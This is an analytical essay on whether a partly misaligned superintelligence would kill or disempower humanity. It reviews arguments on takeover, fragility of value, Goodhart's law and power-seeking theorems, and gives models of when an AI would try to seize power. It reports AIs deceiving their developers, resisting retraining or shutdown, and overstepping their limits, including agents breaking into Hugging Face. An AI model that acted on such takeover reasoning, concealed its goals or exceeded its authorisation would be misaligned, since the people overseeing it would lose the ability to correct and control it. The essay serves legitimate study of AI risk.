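# Would a partly misaligned superhuman AI cause human extinction?

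## Misalignment, takeover and extinction as separate questions

A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what people intended. AI safety researchers have argued for years about what would happen if a superhuman system were misaligned. Some think everyone would die, even if the misalignment were accidental and the system was not hostile to people. Others accept much of that reasoning but expect either that machines would hold power and people would survive, or that a flawed AI would never take power.

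Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the starkest version of the extinction claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). By superintelligence they mean an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, so the thesis is not about today's chatbots. They use "want" to describe behavior. In this sense, the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, regardless of what goes on inside it.

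### How the terms come apart

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, or humanity, would want it to pursue. Most misalignment so far has been harmless. For example, *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a level in a video game called CoinRun. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin, because it had learned the wrong goal.

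A more capable system could also be misaligned without taking over. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two standards that people often treat as one. The first requires an AI to which we would happily hand almost any amount of power. The second requires only that AI systems not take over in a way flagrantly contrary to human intentions and interests. An AI could fall far short of the first standard and still meet the second. Carlsmith thinks the first is the wrong one to focus on.

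Partial misalignment means that some of an AI's goals match human ones while others are missing, underweighted or distorted. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between these defects in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's companion website. An AI that held all human values but gave them little weight might set aside a small share of the universe for people once it had satisfied its other aims. An AI that had some humanlike values but lacked others would not necessarily do so. An AI with distorted values might preserve humanity, but only after altering people to suit its own preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore reject measuring alignment on a single scale, where an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time would count as 95 percent nice.

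AI takeover means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the future of Earth's civilisation without human consent. Writers define its limits differently. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, excludes cases in which the AIs acquire power from humans through deals that they mostly keep, and futures in which digital descendants of people, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power. But a commenter on *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* would call it a bad takeover if broadly cooperative, law-abiding AIs brought about a future that their alien goals made nearly worthless. So two people may agree on everything that happens and still disagree about whether it was a takeover.

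Disempowerment means that humans survive but have no meaningful control over their future. A takeover that spares people would leave them in this position, and Greenblatt notes that the future would probably still be much less good than it could have been. People could also become disempowered without any seizure of power, by gradually handing machines every decision that matters.

Extinction is the death of every human. If an AI uploaded everyone, copying their brains into software that then ran as them, whether it had killed them would depend on the definition of death. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection, but not if they consented. He also counts it as a death if an AI rewires someone, without informed consent, into an extremely different person. On his definition, extinction requires that every human in this universe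 be dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He would not call it extinction if people knowingly chose to cease to exist or to turn themselves into something very unlike humans.

Extinction does not require a takeover either. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer and the easier access it would give to dangerous technologies. On that view, people with an obedient AI could cause a catastrophe, so doubts that an AI would go rogue offer little reassurance.

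Existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, with or without extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a future in which humans live on in what they call a terrarium while an AI uses all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe for itself. They regard that as a tragedy on a cosmic scale, although nobody need die. Conversely, a group that *IABIED Book Review* labels "AI successionists" would see human extinction at the hands of a superintelligence as the arrival of a successor species, with no great loss of value. An estimate of "existential risk from AI" is therefore not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies, and reading it as one causes a good deal of confusion.

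### What the claim needs

To get from "this AI's goals differ from ours" to "everyone dies", four things have to hold.

1. The error in the goals has to matter at high capability. Good behaviour in a chat window covers a narrow range of situations, and a superintelligence would have far more options. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the trouble with imperfect alignment is not the imperfection as such. It is that "AIs find new and better options over time", including options that nobody anticipated or trained for.
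2. The AI has to have both a reason to take power and the ability to do it. Kraus doubts that the ability would follow from intelligence alone, since tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or other AI systems that watch for signs of malice, could stand in the way. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, presses on the reason. She points out that the book assumes, with little defence, that nobody could soon build a system which is superhumanly good at answering questions and has no long-term goals beyond that.
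3. The seizure of power, or the use of it afterwards, has to be lethal. It also has to be lethal to everybody. A war or an engineered plague that killed most people would be a horror beyond any precedent and would still fall short of the claim.
4. Nothing in the AI's motives or its situation may lead it to spare people. A slight concern for human survival might be enough to break the chain here. So might some other party with a stake in human survival and something to offer in return.

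Most reviewers of the book have debated how hard alignment is and how likely takeover is. *IABIED Book Review* reduces the book to four claims: intelligence is powerful, superintelligence is coming, alignment is extremely difficult, and a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction, which would be bad. The review concentrates on the difficulty of alignment and assumes that misalignment would lead to extinction, because its author has seen no good counterargument and doubts that one exists. Kraus asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one, but not what the AI would do with people after it had won. Piper is convinced by the book's claim that most things a superintelligence might do would kill everyone.

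That is a strange distribution of effort, because specialists disagree more about extinction than about takeover. Collier reports in *More Was Possible* that AI safety advocates widely agree a superintelligence would be both capable of world domination and inclined towards it. She says it is more controversial whether human extinction would follow. The book does address extinction in its fifth chapter, which by her count answers five hopes: that humans would be useful to the AI, that they would be trading partners, that some altered kind of human would be useful, that humans would make good pets, and that the AI would not care enough to bother killing anyone. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* gives two relatively central replies to such hopes, which are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

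The four conditions also depend on one another. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that if developers gave an AI real concern for humans, they would probably also have aligned it well enough to prevent a takeover. The AIs that take over would then be the ones least likely to have that concern. This argument may be wrong, since a weak concern for humans could in principle coexist with a strong desire for power. Either way, the probabilities of the conditions can't be estimated separately and multiplied. The estimate for mercy has to be for an AI that has already seized control.

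### Intelligence, goals and power

Two ideas from philosophy and computer science support the expectation that a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposed that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence helps an agent achieve its final goals but doesn't determine what they are. *IABIED Book Review* illustrates this with the book's parable of birdlike aliens who care deeply that each nest hold a prime number of stones. The aliens could become arbitrarily intelligent without coming to find this silly. If the thesis is true, we can't rely on a superintelligence to conclude that it should be kind. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, begins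 its account of the worry with the same idea, that an AI could use superhuman capacities for any kind of goal. It adds that some goals might require the destruction of humanity, by intention or by accident.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals a superintelligence could have. It is equally compatible with one that cares about people and one that only wants to make paperclips. The thesis doesn't predict which goals a particular training method will produce, so concluding that an actual AI will probably have bad goals requires a further argument about how developers train these systems and how reliably they can instill the goals they intend.

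The other idea is instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change, improve themselves and gather resources, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom named the idea and generalized it. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can't make more if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay in operation. It can make more with more metal and energy, so it has a reason to acquire both. Humans might switch it off, and they control most of the metal, so it has a reason to want them out of the way. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other open-ended goal. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* extends the list to persuading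 the programmers that the system is friendly and hiding any sign of misaligned values until victory is nearly certain.

An AI might find power useful and still not try to seize it. Power is useful to most people too, but few attempt a coup, because it is risky and they have other ways of getting what they want. An AI with modest aims, a short horizon or a poor chance of success might reason the same way. Theorists have proved results about power-seeking for idealised agents, but under assumptions that real systems may or may not satisfy. Even if an AI has a motive to take control, it doesn't follow that it would kill the people it displaced. That depends on whether their survival would interfere with its aims and, if so, whether it has any reason to let them live anyway.

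### Indifference and hostility

Almost nobody in this debate expects a dangerous AI to resent its makers. In his best-known line on the subject, from a 2008 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI need feel neither hatred nor love: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." MIRI argues that every living person takes up material that a paperclip maximiser could have turned into paperclips, so leaving that person alone would mean making fewer of them. Soares gave the same account on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die "as a side effect".

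An indifferent AI gives human survival no weight, while a hostile AI gives it negative weight and will use resources to kill people. Human history has many examples of indifference. Piper remarks that humanity has to work quite hard to avoid wiping out other animals by accident, and no one thinks this is because people hate those animals.

An AI that is indifferent to people might still kill them deliberately, for example by releasing a pathogen so that fewer people are left to resist the AI. Greenblatt sorts the deaths that might follow an AI's bid for power into three categories: killing that helps the AI win or keep control, killing that results from industrial growth, and killing, or something equivalent, that the AI actively wants. He thinks the last is unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because people feature so heavily in an AI's training that it might develop a strange preference about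 them.

A very small reason to spare people could be enough to stop an otherwise indifferent AI from killing everyone, wherever keeping people alive takes few resources. The same reason would do little to stop an AI that wanted people dead or had to kill them to win. Those who expect an indifferent AI to cause total extinction are therefore making a strong claim, that no such reason would have any effect, and much of the disagreement is about that claim.

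### The main positions

Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, writes in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* that a takeover could well kill a very large number of people but is much less certain to kill everyone. Greenblatt thinks so too. William MacAskill, a philosopher who reviewed the book and then answered Bensinger's reply, thinks an AI can be imperfectly aligned without being the kind that takes over, though he regards takeover as a serious risk.

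MacAskill thus disagrees with an early step in the book's argument, that an AI with a flawed goal would seize power. Greenblatt assumes for the sake of argument that the AI has seized power, and asks who would survive.

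## How a small error in a goal can become a large loss

The extinction argument depends on an error in an AI's goals mattering a great deal once the AI is very capable. That isn't obvious, because people work with imperfect goals all the time. A salesperson on commission doesn't want exactly what the employer wants, and the firm usually survives. Those who think a superintelligence would be different often argue that human values are fragile. They mean that a goal could match human values almost everywhere and still lead to a future people would consider nearly worthless if a powerful enough system pursued it as far as it could.

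### Leaving out one value

Yudkowsky set out this argument in *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 blog post. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He would be happy with a galaxy of beings who look nothing like people and live lives we couldn't follow. But he thought such a galaxy would come about only if somebody valued it and worked towards it, which a paperclip maximiser wouldn't do.

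Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one part. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted human feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend while doing neither. A mind that put no value on subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this case is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

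Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than people often assume. He accepts that some omissions would preserve value, and claims only that more than one possible omission would destroy it. He also anticipates the objection that any successful mind would feel boredom because boredom is useful. He answers that any agent gains from some exploration, but most would explore for a while and then keep using the best option they had found. The human desire for novelty for its own sake evolved, and other minds needn't share it.

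Yudkowsky later put the thesis more strongly. He compared a goal system that is 90 percent right to a telephone number with nine of ten digits correct, which doesn't connect the caller to somebody 90 percent similar to the person they wanted. In this version, an alien species feels boredom, but much less than humans do, and spends most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with slight changes. Giving boredom too little weight is a different kind of error from leaving it out, and thought experiments alone don't show when the first is as bad as the second.

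### Attributes that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) mathematically models the worry about omissions. In the model, a human cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and more of any attribute is better. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor it can't fall below. The human gives a robot a proxy goal, which stands in for the intended goal but includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then improves the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

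If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable, but the paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which it is terrible. For any level of human utility, however low, complete optimisation of the proxy by any method will eventually take the human below that level if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

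Given some technical assumptions, the theorem applies if each attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that its sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Sensitivity is the extra utility from a little more of an attribute, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. Under this condition, the robot keeps adding to something people already have plenty of by taking away something they have less and less of. If a person instead regarded two attributes as perfect substitutes at every level, the robot could trade one entirely for the other without making that person worse off.

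Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls.

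The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. A service that started above 14.1 is worse off, but the loss is limited, because pushing an attribute below zero in this example uses up resources rather than freeing them. The theorem's unlimited losses are possible only if an attribute can keep getting worse and the robot gains from making it worse.

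One proposed solution is a robot that doesn't change any attribute left out of the proxy. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but someone would have to build a robot that avoids disturbing a large and mostly unknown set of things.

Another remedy is to let the human watch the robot and, at regular intervals, change its goal or switch it off. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before anyone reacted. In that case the human can guarantee only zero utility, by switching the robot off at once. If the robot never wastes resources, the human can do better by updating the goal as the world changes, so that it always names the attributes that matter most at the moment. Utility then improves at each step, provided that the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. In the model, combining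 the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

So an incomplete goal isn't fatal in itself. It becomes dangerous when the goal stays fixed, or when the system acts too fast for its supervisors to correct it or stops them from doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their interactive solution depends on the robot not hindering changes to its goal. A superintelligence with an incentive to protect its goal could violate both that assumption and the speed limit.

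### Too little weight, or none

The theorem concerns attributes that the goal leaves out. A simpler model shows what happens when the goal includes an attribute but gives it too little weight. In this model, an AI splits a fixed budget between *x*, which serves its own aims, and *h*, which people need. If *h* isn't part of its goal, people get nothing.

People still get nothing if *h* has a weight of 0.01, *x* has a weight of 0.99, and value is linear, meaning that the millionth unit is worth as much as the first. The AI loses 0.01 and gains 0.99 for each unit it moves from *h* to *x*, so it moves them all. People would also get nothing if *h* had a weight of 0.49.

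The answer changes if both parts of the goal have diminishing returns. Suppose both are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. The AI then maximises 0.99 ln *x* + 0.01 ln *h*, where *h* is the amount of resources that goes to people and *x* is the rest. It stops moving resources when the last unit is worth the same in either use, which is when 0.99/*x* = 0.01/*h*. People get 1 percent of the budget, which would be a billion stars in a galaxy of 100 billion.

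Other curves give other shares:

| What the AI maximises | What people get |
|---|---|
| *x* | Nothing |
| 0.99*x* + 0.01*h* | Nothing |
| 0.99√*x* + 0.01√*h* | About 0.01 percent of the budget |
| 0.99 ln *x* + 0.01 ln *h* | 1 percent of the budget |
| 0.99*x* + 0.01 ln *h* | About 0.01 of a unit, however large the budget |
| 0.99 ln *x* + 0.01*h* | Everything beyond the first 99 units |

The last two rows use the same weights, but people fare very differently depending on which of the AI's concerns has diminishing returns. If the AI's own aims are linear and its concern for people is logarithmic, people get a small, fixed amount, which may or may not be enough to live on. If its own aims are logarithmic and its concern for people is linear, it takes 99 units for itself and leaves them the rest of the galaxy.

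We can therefore conclude very little from knowing only that an AI is partly misaligned. An AI that places 1 percent of its concern on people might give them nothing or nearly everything, depending on the shape of its preferences. Nobody knows what shape a future system's preferences would have, or whether a simple formula could describe them. Whether an AI would care about people even this much is a separate question.

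The model also assumes that *h* is what people need. *On the fragility of values* locates the difficulty in that assumption. Suppose U is a complete statement of human values and W is an unrelated goal. An AI that maximises W + U will still make a good world, as long as the most it could gain on W is small on the scale of U. On this account, human values are fairly robust once they are fully defined, but fragile during the attempt to define them. An AI with a distorted idea of *h* would spend its 1 percent on the distorted version instead of on what people need.

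The rows where people get nothing are open to an objection raised in the discussion of that essay, which is that things nobody is trying to maximise, such as carbon dioxide, still get made in large quantities. A goal that omits *h* could likewise produce some *h* as a by-product. The budget model rules this out by assuming that *x* and *h* always compete, and so does the constraint in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. An omission would do less harm where human needs and an AI's aims happen to require the same thing.

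### Goodhart's law and extreme errors

A goal can include everything people care about and still measure some of it badly. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, and its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For instance, an AI trained to maximise its score in a racing video game got a high score without completing the course.

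*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a bad measure ruins the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People judge a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the language model to score well with the reward model. The reward model always has some error. To limit the damage, developers subtract from the reward a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour. They measure how far the model has strayed by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new model often does things that the original would almost never have done.

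The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The proofs depend on how quickly extreme errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the original model's chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. If a new model produces errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred, its average reward rises by at least 10 and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million one time in 100,000, its average reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The model can therefore get the same added reward with almost no penalty by making its errors rarer and more extreme. If the chance of an error above *t* falls exponentially, as e^(−*t*), the divergence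 is about 10 in both cases, so rarer and more extreme errors don't reduce the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that when the error is heavy-tailed, some models earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and delivering no more true value than it did. When the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, true value grows without bound as developers relax the penalty. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the same difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors appears without KL divergence, when a system picks at random among all the options that score above a rising threshold.

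"Catastrophic" here means only that the outcome is no better than if nobody had optimised at all. It needn't be worse, because nothing in the basic model makes optimising the flawed measure use up what people need. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it does, and utility can fall without limit. A physical disaster would need both a flawed measure and this competition with people's needs.

Kwa and colleagues also tested a small and a medium-sized reward model. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one of the tests was ambiguous. If the language model had produced the best string they found 1 percent of the time, its reward would have risen by a few hundredths of a point, and its KL divergence from the original model would have been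 more than 13 units.

That is reassuring about those reward models but less so about the method in general. There are more than 10^2000 possible strings, so the evidence can't rule out extreme errors on some of them. Other rewards may also behave differently. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and if developers capped a trading system's reward, the system would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

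Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because errors and true value may be linked. The paper gives an example in which large errors occur only among outcomes of middling value. The highest scores then all go to middling outcomes, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. The paper suggests that a link of this kind may explain a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which optimizing a learned reward too hard made true performance decline.

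The average size of the error in a superintelligence's goal is a poor guide to how much harm the error will cause. A measure can be accurate in every situation its designers check and badly wrong in a few they never thought of. A strong system that looks for high scores will tend to find those few situations, which a weak system would seldom reach.

### Grace's objection

None of this shows that a real AI's goals would contain this harmful kind of error. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that they would ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She argues that humans differ in their values, and might still differ however long they reflected, so human values occupy a region rather than a single point. An AI whose goals fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than a future in which some other human's values prevailed. There is also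 a larger region in which creatures with worse values behave acceptably because of the incentives around them, although Grace expects it to be smaller for advanced AIs. To show that doom follows, she says, someone has to show that alignment will miss by too much, not just that it will be imperfect, and nobody knows how large a miss would be too large.

Yudkowsky's examples of fragility remove one component of value entirely. Grace thinks that is an odd meaning of "fragile", since it implies little about small errors spread across the whole. One could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But a program trained on many photographs doesn't leave out the nose, and almost none of the faces she had seen from an image generator were obviously malformed. A person who writes down human values from memory might leave out boredom, as a child who draws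 a face from memory might leave out the nose. She suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan for AI in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion that value is fragile after the methods changed.

Grace also finds it hard to imagine a goal that is close enough to human values for training to produce it, but still disastrous. Would the AI have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction slightly more than joy?

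In the budget model, consider an AI that puts 51 percent of the weight on satisfaction and 49 percent on joy, where both take the same resources to produce. If the value of each good is linear in the amount produced, the AI will fill the universe with satisfaction and produce no joy. If it is logarithmic, the AI will split its resources 51 to 49, and hardly anybody would complain. Small errors can therefore be harmless, as Grace says, or ruinous, as Yudkowsky says. The weights are the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on how far pursuing one good crowds out the other.

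If a 2 percent difference in weights can ruin a future, as in the linear case, then people should worry about each other too, because a future run according to a neighbour's values might also be ruined. Grace similarly says that anyone who expects such losses should worry about problems more general than AI.

*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) answers Grace at length, while Soares replied briefly to her comparison with faces. He objected that an image generator produces a typical face, whereas the test should be whether the image the machine would rate most facelike, out of all possible images, still looks human. Readers who defended Grace pointed out that modern generators don't search for the most facelike image, so it was unfair to judge them as if they did. Her critics replied that the comparison fails for this very reason. An agent that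 uses a learned model of human values to choose among plans does search for the highest score, and a score that stays accurate under such a search is much harder to build than one that recognises ordinary cases.

I think the critics have the stronger argument if an AI searches widely for the plan that scores best, but the comparison with faces is apt if it mostly imitates what a decent person would do. Grace expects economic pressure to favour systems some way short of full maximisers, partly because a system that pursued a slightly wrong goal with total consistency would cause trouble for its owner too.

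Other critics thought the analogy missed the issue, because a superintelligence would learn what people value just as it would learn chemistry, but might not care about it. Grace partly agrees, saying that training might accidentally produce a system that understood its situation and pretended to have the intended goals until it was free to pursue others. Its real goals could be almost anything. Her optimism about small errors applies to systems that aren't pretending in this way.

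### Why Yudkowsky no longer expects a near miss

Yudkowsky has since moved away from the argument about a missing component. Bensinger, replying to MacAskill, quotes a private comment in which Yudkowsky explains why the 2025 book doesn't rely heavily on fragility. He says current technology is so poor that "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss", such as an AI that cares about love, happiness, novelty and honour but not music or freedom. He expects an AI whose goals include a few terms that look roughly right in training, but whose ideal version of those terms outside training is nothing like what its makers had hoped for.

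This is closer to Goodhart's law than to the parable about boredom. As *IABIED Book Review* reconstructs the book's argument, it still describes human values as a tiny target among all possible goals. The review compares the odds of hitting that target at random to the odds of shuffled metal parts assembling themselves into a Boeing 747. But as with the orthogonality thesis, the size of the target proves little without the further claim that developers aim poorly.

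The book supports that second claim with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to pass on their genes, and they acquired a liking for sweet food and sex because these were once linked to survival and reproduction. Once people had the means, they made contraceptives and sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. The review adds two reasons why machine learning might have a similar result. Several goals may produce identical behaviour in training, in which case training can't distinguish between them, and training may favour whichever goal is simplest.

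The evolutionary case shows that a learned goal can differ from what the process that produced it selected for. It is weaker evidence about how often or how far this happens in AI systems, because developers can deliberately vary the training examples and test the results, which evolution could not do. The case also makes Grace's objection less directly relevant, since she argues that a near miss would probably be fine, and Yudkowsky now says we won't get a near miss. Their remaining disagreement is about how much of the intended goal training can instil, which neither the fragility argument nor the theorems can resolve.

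### Lost value and lost lives

Fragility concerns how much a future would be worth. People could survive in a nearly worthless future, as they do in Yudkowsky and Soares's terrarium, because only some of the things they value are necessary for survival. An AI that eliminated all breathable air would suffocate everyone, while the loss of all novelty would make life dull.

The formal results also depend on what the AI controls. An attribute left out of the goal falls to its minimum because the robot can change it and gains by reducing it. In the budget model, people get nothing because the AI controls the entire budget, including *h*, the part they live on. An AI with the same goal but without that control would have to leave *h* unchanged or take it from the people who hold it now.

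## When a partly misaligned AI would seize power

An AI that doesn't yet control the world's resources has to choose between trying to seize them and settling for what it can get without a fight. MacAskill thinks many misaligned AIs would settle. In his September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he distinguishes imperfectly aligned AIs, which don't always try to do what their developers or users intended, from catastrophically misaligned ones, which try to disempower humanity whenever they get the chance. He thinks today's systems are imperfectly aligned, but he denies that imperfect alignment implies catastrophe.

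MacAskill imagines that the first superintelligence cares only about paperclips, a goal that has nothing in common with ours, but is more risk-averse than a typical person. It prefers a guaranteed amount of resources to a coin flip between double that amount and nothing. If it attempted a takeover, people might catch it and shut it down, so he expects it to prefer a guaranteed salary, which it could spend on paperclips. If he is right, whether an AI rebels depends less on what it values than on how much it values additional resources once it has some.

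### Which goal errors supply a motive

Power would help an AI achieve some mistaken goals but not others. Suppose two AI assistants have both learned to flatter people when they should be frank. They could give identical answers in every test and still have different goals. One values giving a pleasing answer in the current conversation, and running the world would not help it do that. The other values the total amount of approval that people will ever express, so it would gain from shaping what everyone believes and from stopping anyone who might retrain it.

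An AI can also have a second goal that restrains it, such as letting people correct it or switch it off. Researchers call such an AI corrigible. If a corrigible AI had a distorted idea of fairness and a weakness for flattery, its developers could still fix those faults one by one. This works only if training succeeded in making the AI willing to accept correction.

An AI with a narrow goal can still behave badly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done it mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests hadn't reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised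 it to do.

METR's finding suggests that an AI can break into somebody else's systems just to learn how a test is scored. It doesn't show a drive to take over, because understanding a scorer is a limited aim that doesn't require lasting control. The model in the Astra tests overstepped its limits, but that is far from wanting to run the world. Still, both episodes are evidence against the hope that respect for rules alone will restrain an AI whose goals make breaking them useful.

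### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several theorists have tried to determine mathematically whether most goals would make power useful. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states, knows how likely each action is to lead to each state, and gets a reward that depends on its current state.

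In a toy example, an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to a hall with three rooms, any of which the agent can settle in. Each of the four final states has a different reward, and the rewards can be assigned in any order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the possible arrangements, so the agent does best by avoiding it in the other three quarters. If the hall had 99 rooms, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99 percent of the arrangements.

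The general theorem applies when one choice leaves an agent with a copy of all the options another choice would, plus others. For any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the choice with fewer. In this sense, an agent does better under most goals by staying in operation and keeping its options open.

The word "most" depends on counting every arrangement equally, but training doesn't make them equally likely. Developers reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others, so the resulting goals aren't a random draw. The theorem also assumes that agents act optimally. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli loosened that assumption in 2022 and found similar tendencies in many less-than-optimal agents, as long as changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices.

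For takeover, the more serious gap is that the theorem doesn't establish how much risk of failure a typical goal would justify. In the toy case, nobody fights back, and the agent takes no risk by walking through the door with more rooms behind it. An AI that tried to seize power from people might fail.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, preserving its own desires, and having more choices later. He doesn't find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. The bias towards leaving less to chance counts against a risky coup, but in favour of taking control when other people's decisions are the main source of uncertainty.

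David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems on power-seeking don't establish what the argument for catastrophe needs. Elsewhere he says that even if power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, the agent might not pursue it to a degree that would be disastrous for people.

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim often predicts little, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. For example, a post in government is better for some purposes and a fortune in shipping for others. The claim predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since such power is useful for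 nearly any goal. It is therefore most informative about the AIs that would be hardest to stop.

### A secure share or a gamble

To account for the risk of failure, count all the resources at stake as 1. If the AI cooperates, it holds a secure share *s*. If it tries to take everything, it succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing. An AI that values resources linearly expects *s* from cooperating and *p* from trying to take everything, so it tries whenever *p* exceeds *s*. With a 5 percent chance of success, it would cooperate if offered a tenth of the universe but try to take everything if offered only a hundredth.

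The result is different for an AI with satiable preferences, which a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy. If the share *s* is enough to satisfy it and is secure, the AI gains nothing by trying to seize power, however likely it is to succeed. If the AI would keep *s* only with probability *q*, it tries whenever its chance of success *p* exceeds *q*, because keeping *s* and seizing power would satisfy it equally.

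Many preferences would fall between these extremes. Let *u*(*x*) be the value the AI places on a fraction *x* of all resources, with *u*(0) = 0. The AI tries to seize power whenever *p* × *u*(1) exceeds *q* × *u*(*s*). The table gives the chance of success above which an AI would try if cooperation offers it 1 percent of all resources.

| How the AI values resources | If it is certain to keep the 1 percent | If it has an even chance of keeping it |
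|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Square root | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Fourth root | About 32 percent | About 16 percent |
| 1 percent satisfies it fully | It never tries | 50 percent |

If people retrain or delete every misaligned AI they find, such an AI gains nothing by cooperating, and every row of the table changes to zero. Even an AI that would have settled for very little then does better by trying to seize power, however small its chance of success. This policy can therefore give an AI a motive to rebel that it would not otherwise have had.

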